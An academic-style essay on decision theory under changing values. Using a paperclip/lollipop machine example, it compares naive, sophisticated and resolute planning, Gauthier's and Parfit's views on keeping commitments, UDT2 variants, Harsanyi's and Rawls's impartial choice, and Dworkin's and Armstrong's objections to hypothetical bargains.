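A *naive* agent assumes that it will follow whatever plan it now likes best. It turns down the reward of 4 because it expects to get 9, and ends up with 5. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will do on day 2 and settles for 8. The economist Peter Hammond compared these two kinds of choice for people whose tastes change in 1976. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a third kind in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A *resolute* agent adopts the plan worth 9 and carries it out on day 2 because it adopted that plan.

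Naive planning can lead to much larger losses. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that considers only the next two periods and can claim a prize that grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. In each period it plans to claim the slightly larger prize in the next one, so it never claims anything. Sophisticated planning, in which the agent predicts its own later choices, can fail to identify a single plan. The same agent could be ready to claim the prize in every odd-numbered period or in every even-numbered one, and no later self would want to abandon either plan.

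The three kinds of agent also respond differently to the broker.

| Agent | Pays 4 for "trade"? | Pays 0.9 to undo it? | Result, judged before the toss | Result in L, judged by the paperclip self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Yes | Yes | −4.4 | −3.9 |
| Sophisticated | No | — | 0.5 | 1 |
| Resolute | Yes | No | 1 | −4 |

The naive agent loses 4.9 tokens for certain. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would pay to undo the trade, so it refuses the first offer and forgoes the gain. The resolute agent pays 4 tokens for a policy worth 5 and then keeps to it. If the broker could make the adjustment permanent, the sophisticated agent would pay the broker's price of 4 tokens and up to 0.5 more for the guarantee, which the resolute agent doesn't need.

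Neither the sophisticated nor the resolute agent falls for the money pump, so avoiding exploitation is no reason to be resolute rather than sophisticated. The advantage of being resolute is a higher expected value before the toss. In L, however, the resolute agent has no paperclips and has lost 4 tokens, and by the paperclip self's standard even the naive agent did better.

### Reneging judged as a policy

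If both selves renege, the expected outcome under actual-world values is 0.5 paperclips and 0.5 lollipops, compared with 5 of each under "trade". By the weighted-sum theorem, no weights on the two goods make reneging the best policy.

A self that puts more than 10/11 of the weight on its own item does best by serving itself, so each self is coherent when it acts. But no single set of weights can put more than 10/11 on both items, so the policy as a whole is incoherent.

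If the values are branch-bound, the result is the opposite, because "trade" gives neither self anything it wants. An agent with these values would choose self-service from the start, whatever positive weights it used.

So the same acts, one paperclip in L and one lollipop in P, can belong to an incoherent policy or to the best policy available. Someone who sees only what the agent makes cannot tell which. To show that the agent is incoherent, a critic has to restrict the utility functions it might have, because any series of acts is best for an agent that wants to perform exactly that series.

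If the agent's values were branch-bound, it would have no reason to pay the broker for "trade". If it pays 4 tokens, the natural explanation is that it cares at that point about things it may later stop wanting. A bargain that an earlier self actually made is therefore further evidence about that self's values, but it doesn't show that the later self shares them or should.

Christiano blamed such conflicts on the change in values, not on the rule for choosing acts. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, takes the same view of someone who values only the happiness of sentient beings but expects to value only money one day.

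Selves with cross-branch values face the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. If both break the bargain, the policy is incoherent for the same reason as before, but here they have failed to cooperate on something they both still want.

### Rationality at a single time

Brian Hedden's view, which DiGiovanni adopts, is that what a person rationally ought to do now depends only on what she believes and wants now.

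On Hedden's view, when an agent pays for a trade and then pays to escape it, the two payments come from decision-makers with different aims, and the combined loss doesn't show that either was irrational. The agent is like a couple who disagree about the colour of their hall. The wife pays a decorator to paint it blue while her husband is away, and when he comes home he pays to have it painted white again. They have paid twice for the hall they started with and should have coordinated better, but neither reasoned badly in trying to get the colour they prefer.

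This view still allows criticism of the naive agent. When it paid the broker 4 tokens, it could have worked out that its later self would pay him to undo the adjustment, and ignoring that evidence was a mistake at a single time. The view doesn't allow a similar criticism of the later self, because that self acted correctly on its own beliefs and values.

Critics may reply that an agent needs some unity over time to pursue any long project. A man who trains as a doctor in odd years and as a sculptor in even ones will probably become neither, even if he does what he most wants every year. A defender of Hedden's view can answer that the man should plan for his changes of mind, perhaps by choosing a course that he can't easily leave. But this is the sophisticated agent's solution, which works only when such a course exists.

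### Whether being unable to bind oneself is a fault

A series of choices can lead to disaster even when the agent's values never change. Meacham discusses an example that Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne published in 2004. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. She values the whole apple at 1 and each piece in proportion to its size. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10.

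Taking any particular piece makes Eve slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, because no single piece makes the difference between taking finitely many and infinitely many. If she decides about each piece separately, she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing them all. If she could bind herself at the start, she could take the first hundred pieces and stay in Eden with almost the whole value of the apple.

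Arntzenius and his colleagues conclude that Eve isn't irrational. The ability to bind oneself is useful, but they don't regard its absence as a defect of rationality, and rational agents who lack it can be exploited in some situations. A defender of the reneging self could likewise say that it isn't irrational, and that the agent lost the gains from trade because it had no way to fix its later behaviour, just as it might have lost them for lack of money or tools.

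Meacham rejects this defence. He calls the idea behind it the *Binding Principle*, which says that if a theory of choice gives counterintuitive results only for agents who cannot bind themselves, those results do not count against it. In his view, a problem in which Eve can bind herself is a different problem, and the fact that she would be all right there doesn't make her behaviour here look any better. He accepts a weaker principle, that a theory is not at fault for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding. Eve's disaster doesn't meet that condition, because other rules avoid it without binding.

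One such rule, which Meacham calls *committal decision theory*, requires an agent to find the complete strategy that was best by its initial beliefs and utilities, and then to perform the act that this strategy assigns to its present situation. The agent doesn't need willpower or an earlier commitment. Under this rule, Eve follows a strategy of taking only a finite number of pieces.

Meacham also describes a variant that uses the agent's current utilities together with its best estimate of its initial beliefs. The two rules agree about Eve, whose utilities never change, but disagree about the coin. With its initial utilities, the paperclip self in L follows "trade", the best strategy for an agent that liked both items equally, and makes 10 lollipops. With its current utilities, it follows the strategy that would have produced the most paperclips, judged from before the toss. That strategy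 is to make paperclips in both worlds, for an expected 5.5, so it makes a paperclip in L. The lollipop self reasons the same way in P, and the result is self-service.

To keep the bargain, then, the paperclip self has to return to its earlier values as well as its earlier beliefs. Meacham asks why an agent should act on the beliefs it began with, and replies that people who raise this question often assume the standard theory he disputes. His reply doesn't cover values, so the paperclip self could agree that Eve should follow the committal rule and still ask why it should serve a taste for lollipops it no longer has.

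Meacham admits that the committal rules have counterintuitive results of their own. An alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar would do best to go there and not drink. Under the rules, she should go even if she expects to give in and drink. Resolute planning carries a similar risk for anyone who overestimates her resolve.

### Gauthier's argument for keeping one's word

The philosopher David Gauthier argued that breaking an agreement can be irrational even for someone who cares only about how his own life goes. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) adapts an example from David Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better if they harvested together. But the first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing from returning the neighbour's help. The neighbour, who is a good judge of sincerity,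 will help him only if she believes he will help her in return, and he is a poor liar.

Suppose harvesting alone is worth 4 to the first farmer, harvesting with help is worth 10, and helping the neighbour reduces his payoff by 3. If he gets help and returns it, he ends up with 7. Once he has been helped, he could keep all 10 by refusing to help her. But if he believes that refusing would then be rational, and that he is rational, he can't sincerely assure her that he will help. She therefore leaves him to harvest alone, and he gets 4.

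Gauthier thinks this shows that the farmer has the wrong idea of rational deliberation. A way of deliberating should make his life go as well as possible, and it affects his life partly through the assurances it lets him give. If the best way of deliberating leads him to return the help, returning it is rational, even though refusing would benefit him more at that moment.

Gauthier doesn't think people should keep every assurance. His test is whether, when the time comes to act, the person expects to be better off keeping the assurance than if he had never given it. A man who promises to meet a friend no matter what, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for a vital interview, can rationally break the promise. But someone who offers $100 for an object worth that much to him should pay in full, even if he discovers that the seller would have taken $50. The farmer passes the test because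 he gets 7 by keeping his assurance and would have got 4 if he had never given it.

On the actual-world reading, the paperclip self in L fails this test if we judge by its own values, because keeping the bargain leaves it with one fewer paperclip. The farmer benefits before he has to do his part, but the paperclip self would have benefited only in the other world.

The result changes if we use the earlier agent's equal weights, since 10 lollipops are then worth more than one paperclip. It also changes with cross-branch values, provided the lollipop self would keep its side of the bargain, because 10 paperclips in total are better than one. Gauthier's test therefore doesn't settle whether the self has to keep serving its old values. His farmer wants the same thing throughout. Gauthier says in a note that people can reasonably change their minds when their values change, but he leaves that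 possibility aside.

### Parfit's objection

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues that a disposition can be worth having even though it is irrational to act on it. In a case based on one by the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees him take it, realises that threats no longer work on him and prepares to leave. The man, now insane, burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but Parfit denies that this makes burning the manuscripts rational. Burning them does nothing to protect the children, since the robber already knows that the man is insane.

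Parfit's other main example takes place on a desert island, where two people can see each other's true intentions. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The second turns himself into someone who ignores threats, because that is his only way to stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

Parfit uses the case to test three versions of Gauthier's view:

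- It is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it because one reasonably believed that it would make one's life go better. On this version, the second man should refuse the coconut and die, a conclusion that Gauthier once accepted.
- It is rational to act on a disposition if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. Gauthier moved to this version. But if ignoring threats had saved the man's life on an earlier occasion, he should still refuse and die, even with a rescue party already on the beach.
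- It is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that having it now is making one's life go better. The man may then hand over the coconut. But a person who could lose his trustworthiness for just long enough to break a promise secretly may break it too, which Gauthier wanted to rule out.

If we judge by the paperclip self's own actual-world values, only the first version supports keeping the bargain. The agent had good reason to become one that trades, but in L the paperclip self knows that this disposition has left it with one fewer paperclip and that keeping the disposition brings no benefit.

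Gauthier had also argued that people would do better if they accepted his theory of rationality instead of the standard self-interest theory. Parfit reports a reply by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. If the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two conflict. If the self-interest theory is false, the fact that it recommends believing Gauthier's theory is no evidence that Gauthier's theory is true. A similar objection applies to an earlier self that wants its successor to believe that keeping bargains is rational, since the belief might be useful to the earlier self without being true.

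Parfit's examples differ from the coin case because they involve acts that the agent never wanted to do. Burning the manuscripts is an unwanted side effect of the drug, and returning the help is only a burden to Gauthier's farmer. But the agent that liked both items chose "trade" partly because it wanted the 10 lollipops in L. By its values, making them is the best thing to do in L even after the coin has landed, whether or not it has a disposition to keep its word. A self that still cared about lollipops could therefore accept Parfit's objection in full and keep the bargain anyway. The paperclip self disagrees only because it has stopped wanting lollipops, and it would need a reason to serve values that it no longer has.

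## Bargains that nobody made

The landowner and the agent that paid the broker each had an earlier self that made an arrangement. A machine that has wanted paperclips since its builders switched it on has no such earlier self. It can still work out what it would have agreed to before the toss, not knowing whether it would want paperclips or lollipops. The sixth claim covers this machine only if an agreement it never made, and was never in a position to make, gives it a reason to make 10 lollipops.

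### Forgetting one's values too

Ngo came to this question through UDT2, a later version of UDT. Under UDT2, an agent that knows *Y* and has the utility function *U* thinks back to an earlier, less informed state *X*. It briefly searches for the policy *P* that would maximise *U* according to its expectations at *X*, then does whatever *P* prescribes for someone who knows *Y*. Ngo finds it suspicious that the agent gives up most of its knowledge but keeps *U*. He asks how the agent is meant to know what it cares about if it goes back so far that it no longer knows who or where it is.

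Ngo's first repair treats the utility function as one more thing the agent will learn. The policy becomes *P*(*Y*, *U*), which specifies what to do for each combination of knowledge and values. At *X*, the agent picks the policy that best serves all the utility functions it expects to have. Ngo drops this version because it requires adding up different agents' utilities, which have no canonical common scale.

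Ngo then lets the agent at *X* also choose a way of forming values, *V*, which turns what the agent knows into a utility function and puts the results on one scale. The agent would choose *P* and *V* together to make its acts score as highly as possible under the values that *V* produces. Ngo soon withdrew this too, saying only that it doesn't work. One likely problem is that the agent could get a high score by choosing values that are easy to satisfy. In the coin example, it could make itself want lollipops in L and paperclips in P. It would then get 10 items it wanted in either world, though nobody had any reason to prefer those tastes.

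In the version Ngo settles on, the agent goes back to an earlier set of preferences, *U*′, as well as earlier beliefs. *U*′ includes preferences about how its values should develop, and the agent picks *P* and *V* to maximise *U*′. This may require the agent to change what it wants. Ngo admits that this is odd, but doubts that it is odder than requiring the agent to change its policy, since the agent acquired its values through some process anyway. He says this brings UDT closer to an ethical theory. Unlike ordinary decision theory, which takes an agent's values as given, this procedure can override them.

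A student who has changed her mind has earlier preferences to go back to. The paperclip machine has none, so someone would have to supply *U*′ for it.

One reader thought that UDT needed no repair. If *V* is fixed at the start, the agent can treat *V*'s output as one more observation and apply UDT as before. The reader added that this suits only an agent with rigid values, not one whose values and concepts develop together. Another reader pointed out that UDT's developers had assumed a preference that never changes and is separate from knowledge. On that assumption, an agent whose current utility function differs from its original one has a bug, and should keep acting on the original.

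### The impartial observer

Economists had already faced Ngo's problem. William Vickrey in 1945 and John Harsanyi in 1953 each imagined an observer who ranks income distributions without knowing which position she will occupy, and who has an equal chance of each. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, compares the two. Vickrey's observer judges every income by her own tastes, like the UDT2 agent that keeps *U*. In a 1955 footnote, Harsanyi required his observer to judge each position by the tastes of the person who holds it, as the agent in Ngo's first repair does. Mongin doubts that Vickrey's observer is impartial enough to make a moral judgment, because she never takes another person's point of view.

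Harsanyi's observer runs into the problem of scales. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, illustrate his argument with two people, Ann and Bob, who are to receive some fruit. Each has a utility scale that runs from 0 for the worst fruit to 1 for the best. When the observer imagines being Ann, she must share Ann's preferences. But she also has to place the two ends of Ann's scale on a scale of her own. If being Ann with the best fruit scores *v* and being Ann with the worst scores *w*, a fruit that Ann values at *a* scores

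*w* + *a*(*v* − *w*).

The observer does the same for Bob and averages the two scores, which gives a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities. Suppose Ann's utilities run from 0 to 1 on the observer's scale, and Bob's from 0.4 to 0.6. Moving Ann from her worst outcome to her best then counts five times as much as doing the same for Bob, but neither person's preferences require that ratio. Mongin argues that Harsanyi never justifies his assumption that all observers would place the scales alike. If they don't, their weighted sums will differ. Ngo's *U*′ has the same weakness, since agents with different earlier preferences would weigh the same possible selves differently.

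Harsanyi's society also differs from the coin toss in that everyone the observer might become exists. *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer* (2010) distinguishes two kinds of lottery that such an observer has to consider. An *identity lottery* decides whom she becomes and an *outcome lottery* decides what then happens to that person, whereas the coin toss decides both at once.

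An observer who becomes the paperclip machine also finds herself in L. If she judges each position only by what its holder gets there, the values she adopts are branch-bound, and she prefers "self-service" to "trade". Not knowing who she will be therefore makes the bargain attractive only if she also cares about paperclips in a world where nobody wants them.

### Rawls and the constitution-makers

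In John Rawls's *original position*, people choose the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own tastes, talents and ambitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* entry stresses that Rawls presents the result as a general agreement, whereas earlier writers had imagined the judgment of one impartial person. The encyclopedia also describes the parties as trustees who do their best for the people they represent without knowing morally irrelevant facts about them. Rawls argued that they would choose the widest liberty compatible with the same liberty for all, and would accept only inequalities that benefit the worst-off.

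As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, Rawls doesn't let the parties use probabilities and has them judge each arrangement by its worst position. With cross-branch values, this rule favours "trade", because each self gets a total of 10 instead of 1. It would still favour "trade" if the chance of ever wanting lollipops were one in a million, because a Rawlsian party, unlike Harsanyi's observer, can't give an unlikely self less weight.

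In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock describe people whose ignorance is real. The people writing a constitution know who they are, but cannot predict which side they will be on in later votes. Suppose a town pays for road repairs out of a general property tax and lets any resident order them. Residents would have their own streets repaired largely at their neighbours' expense, and the town would spend too much on roads, so nobody would choose that rule in advance. Requiring everyone's consent would prevent the waste, but each resident could then hold out for better terms. Someone who can't predict her place in future disputes looks for a rule in between that minimises the combined cost of other people's decisions and of reaching agreement. Buchanan and Tullock compare this to players discussing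 the rules before a game, when none of them knows which rule will help whom.

Self-interest is enough here without a veil, but only while people are unsure which side they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock accept that members of a dominant group who expected to stay dominant would have no economic reason to grant everyone else an equal part in government. The paperclip machine in L is like a member of that group, since it has never been unsure which side it is on. Pettigrew's prospective parent is more like the constitution-makers if he can't predict how parenthood will change him.

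### Which possible values to include

Ngo thinks it can be right to pay the lollipop maximiser in his original example. But he says it would be "nuts" to agree if a pain-maximiser pointed out that pain is much easier to create than pleasure and made the same request.

The two requests have the same form. Suppose that in world A one unit of effort makes 10 units of pain or 1 of pleasure, and the agent wants pleasure. In world B the figures are reversed and the agent wants pain. Let *k* be how bad the pleasure-loving self considers a unit of pain, compared with how good it considers a unit of pleasure. At even odds before the toss, that self expects

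½(1 − *k*)

from self-service and ½(10 − 10*k*) from a trade. The trade is better only if *k* is below 1. A self that thinks pain at least as bad as pleasure is good has nothing to gain, which explains part of the difference from lollipops. But if *k* is one-half, the trade raises its expected value from 0.25 to 2.5. Many people would still refuse to create pain for the sake of a self that never existed, and the bargaining theory gives them no grounds for it.

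They might say that they could never have become pain-maximisers. Such a claim is easy to check for the coin's machine, because its builders had only two designs, but for a person it depends on how much of the past she imagines changing. With other parents she might have loved company, and with a different brain she might have loved almost anything. Or they might exclude the pain-maximiser because its values are bad, but then they are using the values they already have to choose the parties to the bargain. The paperclip machine could exclude the lollipop machine in the same way.

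Someone also has to set the probabilities. Let *p* be the probability of world L, and suppose the agent has actual-world values. "Trade" does better by the paperclip standard if 10(1 − *p*) is greater than *p*, and by the lollipop standard if 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*. Both hold only when *p* is between 1/11 and 10/11. Outside that range, the selves would have to find a less equal bargain. The builders' coin makes *p* one-half, but a woman who has always loved solitude has no similar source for the probability that she would have loved company.

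Harsanyi gives every position the same chance. Mongin finds two steps in his argument for this: an impartial observer should imagine that she doesn't know who she is, and someone who doesn't know should treat all the positions as equally likely. Mongin thinks the second step is especially easy to criticise. Harsanyi can at least count the members of a society, but there is no agreed count of possible tastes. If someone treats eleven flavours of lollipop as eleven tastes, paperclips get a chance of 1/12, which is below the range where "trade" benefits both sides.

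Mongin explores a version in which observers may have different probabilities. They then reach different rankings, and impartiality no longer singles one out. One of Ngo's readers similarly argued that UDT has no privileged way to assign these starting probabilities. A paperclip machine that doesn't want to keep its side of the bargain can decide that it had a 95 per cent chance of wanting paperclips.

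There may also be a limit to how far back an agent can go. Ngo compares a bet on whether the millionth digit of pi is odd with a bet on whether there are infinitely many primes. An agent could easily know everything else it knows without knowing the digit. But an agent that was unsure about the primes would probably be unable to do much advanced mathematics, so it is hard to say what it would want. Similarly, someone who tries to forget all her tastes might have no preferences left to bargain with.

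### Whether an imaginary agreement binds anyone

Even if everyone accepted the same list of possible selves, with the same odds and scales, the paperclip machine could object that it never agreed to anything. Dworkin makes this objection to Rawls in *The Original Position*. A signed contract is a reason to hold people to its terms, even if one of them misjudged his own interests. But Dworkin says a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

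Suppose a man owns a painting and doesn't know its value. On Monday he would have sold it for $100, but luckily for him nobody offered. On Tuesday he discovers that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have agreed on Monday.

Dworkin separates a person's *antecedent* interest, which depends on what she knows when she chooses, from her *actual* interest, which depends on how things turn out. Before a race, selling a ticket on a longshot for twice what she paid may be in the holder's antecedent interest. That doesn't entitle anyone to take it from her at that price when the horse is about to win. Someone who tells the paperclip machine that "trade" was a good deal before the toss is appealing to its antecedent interest. The machine can reply, as the ticket holder could, that it isn't bound by a deal it never made,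 even if accepting that deal would have been in its interest beforehand.

He does allow that hypothetical consent can matter. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding and has every reason to think he would consent to a transfusion, that helps to justify giving him one, even if he later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns it. The man's wishes when the doctor acted matter here, not his later ones, and his hypothetical consent is evidence of them. The paperclip machine wanted nothing when the coin landed, so its imagined consent can't be evidence of what it wanted then.

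A hypothetical agreement may also help to show what is fair. In another of Dworkin's examples, some poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One player knows he is going to win and refuses to abandon the hand. His opponent may say that the player would have agreed to abandon it if asked before the game. This doesn't commit the player to anything, but it suggests that the solution is so fair and sensible that only someone about to win would reject it. The argument depends entirely on the solution being fair. If the player would have agreed only because his opponent insisted and he badly wanted to play, his hypothetical agreement is no evidence of fairness.

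According to *The Original Position Revisited* (Engelmann, 2010), Dworkin argues that since hypothetical agreements don't bind, the original position doesn't justify Rawls's principles. A defender might resist that inference, as in the poker game, by using the imagined agreement as evidence of fairness. Rawls himself gave an answer of this kind, which Dworkin quotes. He said people should care about the original position because they already accept the conditions built into it, or could come to accept them through philosophical reflection.

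Dworkin replies to a related defence, that the veil only stops people from bargaining for unfair advantages. If a principle is obviously unfair, he says, we can rule it out directly, without imagining that anyone is ignorant. If it isn't, the veil changes which choice is in people's interest, so what they choose behind it doesn't show what is in the interest of people who know who they are.

The appeal to fairness is weaker still for possible selves. Continuing the poker hand loses the other player money, but the paperclip machine in L takes nothing from the lollipop machine by making a paperclip, because the lollipop machine doesn't exist. A defender of the bargain could say that the machine owes its tastes to luck, just as people owe their talents to luck, and that luck shouldn't decide which tastes are satisfied. An agent that accepted this would have a moral reason to make the lollipops.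 But it would then care about more than paperclips, and the original argument was supposed to work for an agent that cares only about paperclips.

### Insurance sold too late

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that can't affect or contact one another but can predict one another's actions. In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong (2017) argues that an agent gains nothing by agreeing to the proposal that every agent should follow an ideal bargain among all possible values, weighted by how probable they were. The proposal requires each agent to ignore the fact that it exists and other possible agents don't.

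He imagines that Omega, a perfect predictor, tells someone there was a 50-50 chance she would have been born with radically different values, ones she considers stupid. His argument that she has no reason to follow those values can be set out in four premises.

1. What moves an agent to change its way of deciding is that it expects to gain by the change.
2. An agent that exists and has its values gains nothing by agreeing to serve values it might have had.
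3. It could have gained only by agreeing before its values were settled.
4. It did not exist then.

The agent therefore never had a moment when agreeing would have benefited it. Fire insurance is worth buying while the house might still burn, but this agent is offered insurance against having been a different agent only after it knows which agent it is. Armstrong adds that an agent that refuses the deal will never wish it had a different decision theory, since it would gain nothing from the switch. He concludes that neither humans nor the agents they create need to accept such deals.

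The second premise is true of the paperclip machine if it has actual-world values. The fourth is false of an agent that exists for a while before it learns what it values. For three seconds, Demski's machine doesn't know whether people value puppies or rainbows, and that is long enough for it to commit itself. The argument therefore does not apply to Demski's bargain or the medical student's, but only to values that an agent has known since it began.

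Armstrong allows some exceptions. In one, the agent might be a simulation run before the real agent exists. Suppose the lollipop machine in P would simulate the paperclip machine in L, and would make 10 paperclips only if the simulated machine made 10 lollipops. A paperclip machine that seems to be in L can't tell whether it is real or simulated. If it thinks the two are equally likely, and cares about real paperclips, making lollipops is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5 to it, while making a paperclip is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. These are the same figures as before the toss, so the machine again has a reason to make lollipops. If it is sure that it is real, it has no such reason. Armstrong previously argued that it shouldn't matter whether a predictor simulates an agent or predicts it in some other way, but he now thinks that argument was wrong.

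An agent could also gain by agreeing to the ideal bargain if a large network of others had committed to following and enforcing it. If they would destroy two of the machine's paperclips whenever it refused to give up one, it should give up the one. But it would then be responding to a real threat, and the imagined agreement would give it no further reason to comply.

The remaining exception concerns *modal realism*, the view that other possible worlds are as real as this one. If modal realism were true, and the machine cared about what happened in worlds where it had never existed, it would have reason to trade with the agents there. Armstrong regards that as ordinary acausal trade. He sees no philosophical difference between another world and a part of this one too far away to affect.

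### A mugging that comes as a surprise

Armstrong thinks that, by the same reasoning, an agent shouldn't pay in a counterfactual mugging if it first hears of the game after the coin has landed against it. He compares this with a version in which Omega's request depends on whether 17 × 19 is 323. The agent could commit to paying before it works out the answer, but it does better to do the multiplication. Likewise, an agent that learns of the mugging and the result together is lucky to know the result already, and has no reason to act as though it didn't.

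If gain is the only motive, Armstrong is right about this agent. But it existed before the toss, so it could have decided years earlier to pay in every game of this kind, even without hearing of this one. Omega would then have rewarded it if the coin had landed the other way. Armstrong agrees that any reasonable agent would adopt such a policy early. His argument therefore only excuses an agent that hasn't yet adopted one, and once this game has surprised it, even that agent has a reason to adopt the policy for future games. The paperclip machine, by contrast, could not have prepared, and it won't face a second toss for its original values.

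A participant in another online discussion draws this distinction more personally. He would not pay in a mugging that depended on whether 1 + 1 = 2, but he probably would if it depended on a complicated mathematical statement he hadn't yet worked out. He identifies strongly with the person he was a moment before he learned the answer, and wants to go along with what that person would have wanted. The machine has no such earlier self to identify with, because no earlier version of it was ever in doubt about paperclips.

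### If only one world is real

Armstrong's last exception depends on caring about other worlds. In a forum exchange about UDT, one participant says he cares intrinsically only about the real world. As he sees it, people defend acting as if they cared about unreal worlds by appealing to norms of rationality that link a person's choices at different times. He finds no independent support for those norms and thinks it would be a mistake to pretend his preferences are other than they are.

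The other participant finds this puzzling. Suppose someone is sure that only one world is real, and cares only about that world. Her later self knows more about which world it is, so he doesn't see why her earlier self would ever want to overrule her later one. The conflict would make sense as a change of values if she believed that many worlds were real and stopped caring about each one once she learned she wasn't in it. But that seems to him a strange way for an altruist to care.

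The first participant answers with the example of Parfit's hitchhiker, who knows more at the cash machine than he did in the desert but also has different incentives. The example explains why the earlier self would want to bind a later self who knows more, without assuming that either self cares about unreal worlds.

But neither it nor the puzzle it answers gives the paperclip machine a reason to keep the bargain. Both concern someone whose earlier self wanted to bind her, and the machine had no earlier self. The participant who raised the puzzle no longer fully endorses UDT, but says that if he follows something like it in future, he will do so because he thinks it right at the time, not because he once committed himself. A paperclip machine could decide on similar grounds that it ought to make lollipops, but it would need a philosophical argument, since by its own values it loses a paperclip.

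The machine's builders may have wanted it to trade. The participant who would pay for complicated mathematics discusses a similar program, which knows from the start a fact that its programmer didn't know when writing it. The program could work out the odds from before that fact was known, but it has never believed them. The programmer would have preferred it to act on those odds, and would have hard-coded this if the programming had been less sloppy. The participant considers the choice between the two standpoints open, but personally favours acting on what the program knows.

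Ngo suggests that evolution hard-codes some policies of this kind. He describes a commitment as a part of the mind that still influences decisions but no longer learns, and gives a strong fear of death as an example. Such a fear may have been a good policy for human ancestors on average, and it affects people who never agreed to it. But the fact that evolution installed it doesn't show that someone who could remove it should keep it.
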